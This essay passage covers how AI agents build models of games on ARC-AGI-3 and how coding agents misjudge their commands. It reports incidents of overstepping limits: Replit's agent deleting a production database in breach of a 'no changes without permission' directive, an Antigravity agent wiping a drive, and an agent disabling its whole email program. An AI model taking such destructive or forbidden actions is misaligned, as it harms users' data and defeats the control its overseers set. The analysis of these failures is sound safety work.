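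A note like this replaces a picture of 4,096 cells with the few facts that affect the next move. It is short enough to keep even on the standard setup, and the agent can plan with it by using its rules to predict the results of moves it hasn't tried. Opus 5 had shown something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections and solved five games that no AI had solved before. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models, was delighted by Astra's notes but cautioned that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

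Other developers make the agent write its rules as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduce a harness called Schema, which divides the work as follows:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts how each action changes those properties.
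3. Test the program against the moves made so far, and correct it where it is wrong.
4. Plan inside the program, carry out the plan in the game, and revise both if the results are unexpected.

The third step checks a rule against everything the agent has already seen, which uses no actions. The fourth step lets the agent make its mistakes inside the program instead of in the game. In Schema, the agent writes its own transition function, whereas value iteration must be given one.

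With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.33% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached 99%. These scores somewhat overstate Schema's performance, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which it scored below 80, using a stronger language model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the secret ones.

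A harness that does well on some games may be useless on others. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a language model search its own history by running Python code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation had given harness builders only three games, and it concluded that strategies tuned to familiar games don't transfer reliably. This is why its official leaderboard leaves out harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3.

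The competition is a harder test of such methods, because the games are secret and the agents run on limited hardware without internet access. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first mid-year prize by having a small open language model play by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the overall competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This agent tests its hypotheses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The list of rejected hypotheses addresses a weakness of GPT-5.5, which kept returning to theories without reason. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

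NVIDIA (2026) also built an agent system around Claude Opus 5 and reports that it scored 100%, compared with 30% for Opus 5 alone. Opus 5 was evidently capable of much more than its score on the standard setup suggested.

### Does winning require a model?

A perfect score doesn't prove that an agent has a model of the game. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program would fail as soon as a level differed from the recording, and it can't play a secret game. Opus also passed the first level of ka59 with a wrong model of the game.

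A high score on the secret games, reached in fewer actions than most people need, is good evidence that an agent has a model of the games, though the model may leave out parts of a game that the agent never had to use. Recordings don't explain such a score because the games are secret, and luck doesn't explain it either. If random play wins a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of winning five such levels in a row on the first attempt is at most one in 10²⁰. An agent that uses so few actions also can't try every possibility, so it must be predicting the results of at least some actions before it takes them.

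Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, that one can recover the transition function from a competent agent's choices between either-or tasks. If actions have fixed results, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, and the theorem's error bound is zero.

Suppose that a key in a game always moves a block to the left. The agent can choose between two tasks. The first succeeds if the agent presses the key and the block moves left, and the second succeeds if the agent presses the key and anything else happens. Only the first can succeed, so an agent that has any success at tasks of this kind must choose it, and an observer can infer the rule exactly from that choice. When the result depends on chance, both tasks succeed some of the time, and an observer needs much longer tasks to measure the probability that the block moves left.

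However, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that an agent meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies to an agent that can pursue a large variety of goals in one environment, whereas each level of a game has a single goal. An agent could win every level and still be unable to do anything else with the same objects. Setting new goals after a win would test this. If someone had asked Opus to put a character on a particular empty cell in ka59, it would presumably have clicked there and failed, which would have exposed its false rule before the second level.

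The theorem also describes an agent that is already competent, whereas the benchmark mainly measures how a player new to a game becomes competent. At most, the theorem applies to the agent at the end of a game, together with its memory. The proof requires a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other, but a player who completes a level of ARC-AGI-3 can't go back to it.

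Another objection is that an agent may not "have" a model just because an observer can recover the rules from its choices. Recovering them shows that the choices contain the information, but not where the agent stores it or whether the agent uses it to look ahead. Astra's notes and Schema's programs are more direct evidence, because a reader can compare the predicted rule with the game and see the plan that follows from it. The reasoning that the adapter preserves is less helpful because outsiders can't read it.

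An agent's success may also depend on how much it learned before the game began. The foundation believes that leading language models had effectively practised for its two earlier tests, either by design or by accident. One sign was that a Gemini model used the tests' colour numbering correctly without being told it. Training on many invented games could likewise give an agent a good prior for ARC-AGI-3. The agent would still have to find out which rules hold in a particular game, but it would have fewer candidates to consider. People also have such a prior, from a lifetime of moving objects around, so having one doesn't make the agents' success spurious, but it makes it harder to predict how they would do in an environment with a quite different kind of rule.

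### When a mistake costs only moves

The benchmark combines learning speed and risk into one score. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards. That is true if each action is about equally dangerous, but an agent can also save actions by taking a shortcut past a fatal drop, and it then scores higher for choosing the more dangerous route.

Players can usually recover from mistakes in these games. Undo is a standard control, though a game doesn't have to offer it. People in the foundation's study could restart the current level at any time. Some games can be lost. In ls20 the player has three lives, and an error can use up a life that the player can't regain during that attempt. Restarting the level, if the player is able to, restores the lives.

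An agent that can restart after falling into a trap can still reach the goal, but it uses more actions. On the twelve-cell grid with the hidden pit, suppose the agent falls in on its second move, restarts, which takes one action, and then follows a safe route of five moves. It has used 8 actions instead of 5 and scores (5/8)² = 39%. Without a restart it would never reach the goal, and in a game it also could not reach any later level. The agent's model and planning are the same in both cases, so the goal stays reachable only because the designers let the player start again.

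An agent can permanently lose a goal by reaching the official limit on actions. If the median person finishes a level in 20 actions, the agent is allowed 100. If it spends 60 on a false theory and the right plan takes 50, it runs out ten actions short of the goal and never reaches the next level. Many small mistakes can therefore make a goal unreachable, though no single wrong keypress can use up the whole allowance.

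In games like these, it makes sense to press an unfamiliar key early, while there is plenty of time to use what the player learns. A good score shows that an agent does this efficiently, but not whether it would avoid pressing a key that might delete something it couldn't restore.

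## A coding agent that misjudged what its commands did

In July 2025, a coding agent lost a user's files while moving them to a new folder. The agent was Gemini CLI, a Google program in which a language model runs commands on the user's computer. The user, Anuraag Gupta, is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The agent was acting within its instructions, since Gupta had asked for the move, but it was wrong about what its commands had done.

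### Command by command

Gupta told the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent found it couldn't rename that folder, so it decided to create a new one next to it and move everything there. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the rest from Gupta's account. The site frontpage has a copy of a long discussion in which programmers went through the commands.

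| Command | What the agent apparently expected | What reportedly happened | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The folder exists | It doesn't | Inferred, because nobody could find the folder later |
| Move everything into it | All files and subfolders are in the new folder | The files left the old folder, but the subfolders stayed | Commenters' reading of the session; where the files went is inferred |
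| Move the subfolders one at a time | The rest is in the new folder too | The old folder was empty | The agent's own message; what became of the subfolders is unknown |
| Find the files and move them back | They are in the new folder | The agent found nothing | Gupta's account |

The second column is itself an inference from what the agent did next.

According to Gupta, the Windows "move" command renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. Suppose there are three files, A, B and C. The first move renames A to "anuraag_xyz project". The second gives B the same name and overwrites A, and the third overwrites B, so only C survives. If the folder had existed, the same command would have kept all three.

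This explanation may be wrong. Gupta admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and to writing the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter on frontpage reported that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name, and another that it creates the missing folder. These reports conflict, but neither behaviour would destroy the files. A third commenter noted that the last file should have survived under the new name, yet the session showed no such file. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats the overwriting account as an allegation and links to Gupta's public issue report. It is fairly clear that the agent moved the files without confirming that the destination folder existed, but unclear how the files were lost.

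### One look at the disk

After the first command, the agent could have listed the contents of the parent folder to check that the new folder existed. If it was missing, the agent could have tried again or told Gupta while every file was still in place. WinBuzzer reports that the agent never made this check, which programmers call a read-after-write check.

Suppose creating a folder fails with probability q, and losing the files is as bad as losing L commands' worth of work. The check takes one command, so it is worthwhile if qL is more than 1. If one attempt in 1,000 fails, the agent should check whenever the files are worth more than 1,000 commands of work. At five seconds per command, 1,000 commands take about 83 minutes.

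The agent might not have been able to check that the new folder existed. It later wrote that security restrictions kept it from searching outside its project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. But an agent that can't confirm that a folder exists still has a reason not to move someone's only copy there. It could ask the user to look, or choose a command that does no harm if the folder is missing. One commenter showed that when the destination ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder and, if that folder is missing, reports an error and moves nothing.

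The agent may have known how "move" works when the destination exists, in which case its rule was right but it was wrong about the state of the disk. A planner using Stern and Juba's cautious action rules would have avoided the mistake if the folder had existed in every recorded move, because the planner would then have treated "the folder exists" as a precondition.

The agent got a second warning after the first move, when the subfolders were unexpectedly still there. It treated them as work left to do, although its wrong prediction was a good reason to check where the files had gone.

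### Making the loss recoverable

Measures outside the agent let the user undo its mistakes, though they don't improve its model. A backup works if the agent can't change it. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project, can restore any version the user has saved. Several commenters on frontpage save a version before each request to an agent. Gemini CLI's documentation page *CLI commands* mentions checkpoints that the program creates automatically before it modifies files.

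Git, the most common version-control program, keeps its history in a folder called ".git" inside the project, where an agent can delete it. Kingarrrt, a Gemini CLI user, reports in *agent deletes user's .git* that this happened in early 2026. The agent was repairing a project nested inside another one. It renamed a .git folder as a backup, set up the nested project again, and then made an error that deleted the user's history. The file system had been taking its own snapshots, so kingarrrt lost nothing.

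A trial run can also expose a wrong prediction, but not every trial will. If Gupta's explanation is correct, a trial with one file would have run without an error, because renaming a single file overwrites nothing. The agent would have needed to try two files or look inside the new folder afterwards.

Giving the agent a copy of the project helps. Restricting it to one folder wouldn't have been enough, because the files it lost were inside the project. Gupta had set up a separate test folder for these experiments, which limited the damage.

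### The agent that broke an instruction

The same month, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent ran the command that wiped it, then wrote that it had violated a directive in the project's files: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Another directive required it to show all proposed changes before making them.

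A better model of the command's effects might not have prevented this. The directive covered harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so an agent that predicted every effect correctly would still have broken it by running the command. Following instructions perfectly wouldn't have saved Gupta's files, because the agent was doing what Gupta had asked. A program that blocks changes until the user approves them would have stopped Replit's agent, but Gupta also expected the move to work and would probably have approved it.

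The two faults can occur together. Replit's agent may also have misjudged what its command would do, and the reports don't settle this.

Another error concerned whether the data could be recovered. Hackaday reported that everything was lost, and flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* quotes a press report that the platform said it couldn't restore the database. But WinBuzzer reports that Lemkin eventually got the data back. Anyone who believed the data was gone for good would have given up on a goal that was still reachable, just as the agent on the grid stayed at the start because of imaginary pits.

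### Incidents of 2026

The deleted .git folder belongs with Gupta's case because kingarrrt describes an error during a planned repair, not a breach of an instruction. A more destructive case from mid-2026 belongs there too. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the agent wiped a hard drive. The agent said it had run "rmdir /s /q \", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A backslash by itself stands for the top of the drive, so the command deleted the user's personal folders and bypassed the recycle bin.

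Here the agent had to find out what the backslash referred to before deleting anything, for instance by listing the contents of the same path. A check after the command would have come too late. For Gupta's agent, a check after the first command was early enough only because creating a folder destroys nothing.

An agent can also wrongly assume that a deletion has succeeded. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes an agent that was supposed to keep something confidential and had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

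Fortune (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can specify which actions need their permission, but that some programmers let it make more decisions on its own to save time. One user, Grigorev, told the magazine that AI assistants save a lot of time, but hoped others would learn from Grigorev's mistakes and adopt the safeguards.

### What an incident report leaves out

These reports don't show how often such errors occur, because nobody in them counts the operations and people rarely write about a move that worked. If 100 people reported lost files in a year, that would be one reported loss per 10,000 operations if agents moved or deleted files a million times that year, but one per ten million if they did so a billion times. Several commenters on frontpage describe similar deletions by Claude, but people who have lost files are more likely to join a discussion about lost files.

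The reports also don't show what the agent internally represented. After the loss, Gemini CLI wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess from the record of the session. One commenter argued that such explanations are only role-play and have no predictive value. Another replied that the agent can at least read a long record faster than the user can. Both points seem fair, so the explanation is a lead to check against the commands.

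The commands are consistent with several explanations. The agent may have predicted that the folder existed, or that "move" would create it, or it may have produced a familiar sequence of commands without predicting anything. A single incident provides only one run, but a researcher could test this by restarting the agent many times from just after the first command, sometimes with the folder present and sometimes with a visible error. If its next command never changed, the agent wasn't using that information.

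### A game with tiles of undisclosed effect

Controlled tests supply the missing counts. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests language models in a grid game where the player must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The player sees only the 5 by 5 block of cells around it. It can move, interact with the cell in front of it, scan a wider area, or measure nearby hidden cells to reveal them. Each of these actions except moving uses energy.

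The grid contains hazards and *rule tiles*. Hazards carry a penalty and can spread. The instructions list what a rule tile might turn into but not the conditions for each outcome. If the player's energy is high, interacting with the tile produces a key half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty.

By default, the map starts with two key fragments and two rule tiles, so the player has to get the third fragment from a rule tile or a hidden cell. Suppose there are no hidden cells and a failed attempt uses up the tile. A player that tries both tiles with high energy has a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance of getting the fragment, but one that has spent its energy can't get it and can no longer reach the goal. Scanning for information can therefore put the goal out of reach, because it uses energy that the rule tiles require.

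The main test added noisy observations, moves that sometimes fail and rules that change during play. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 | All 150 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
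| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. But with 50 games, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so much of that change could be due to chance. The top three are nearly tied over all 150 games.

Qwen3's failure is clearer. It interacted with tiles early and often, rarely scanned or measured, and used up most of its energy. GPT-5 mini scanned and measured the most early on. This helped it win in the fewest steps, averaging 42 on the largest grid against 85 for GPT-5.2, but didn't help it win more often, and it won fewer games than the other three leading models.

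The models in this test are about a year old, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that newer ones would do much better. The game is also hard in several ways, so a loss doesn't show that a model misunderstood the rule tiles.

### Exploring before the task

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to let an agent explore before it knows its task. The tests used three text environments: a household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. An agent first explored for up to 100 steps. The researchers measured its *coverage*, the share of a prepared list of places, objects and other facts that it discovered. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted the tasks with a summary of what the agent had found.

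| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the small model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | −2.2 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 31% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | +8.6 points |

The small model succeeded 23.4% of the time without exploration. The best explorer raised this to 32%, but the three weakest lowered it. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to incomplete or noisy notes, and found the same effect when they cut exploration to ten steps in the household environment.

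Training an agent only to complete tasks made it explore less, with Qwen3-4B's coverage falling from 29% to 19%. Ye and colleagues therefore added one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five task runs. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate from 73.9% to 77.2% without a separate exploration phase. With an exploration phase, it reached 79.5%, compared with 73.5% for the agent trained only on tasks.

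The failed runs are closest to what happened to Gupta. Agents trained only on tasks often repeated an invalid action after the environment showed that it had failed, and they never recovered from an error. With exploration practice, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the recovery rate rose to 20%.

Success rates in these environments don't measure damage done while exploring. On a real computer, an agent that tries commands freely for 100 steps could delete the files it is supposed to organise, so it should explore a copy or use only read-only commands. Exploring beforehand also wouldn't have revealed Gupta's missing folder, because the agent hadn't yet tried to create it. The agent could have learned how "move" treats a missing destination, but it would still have had to check the disk again during the task.
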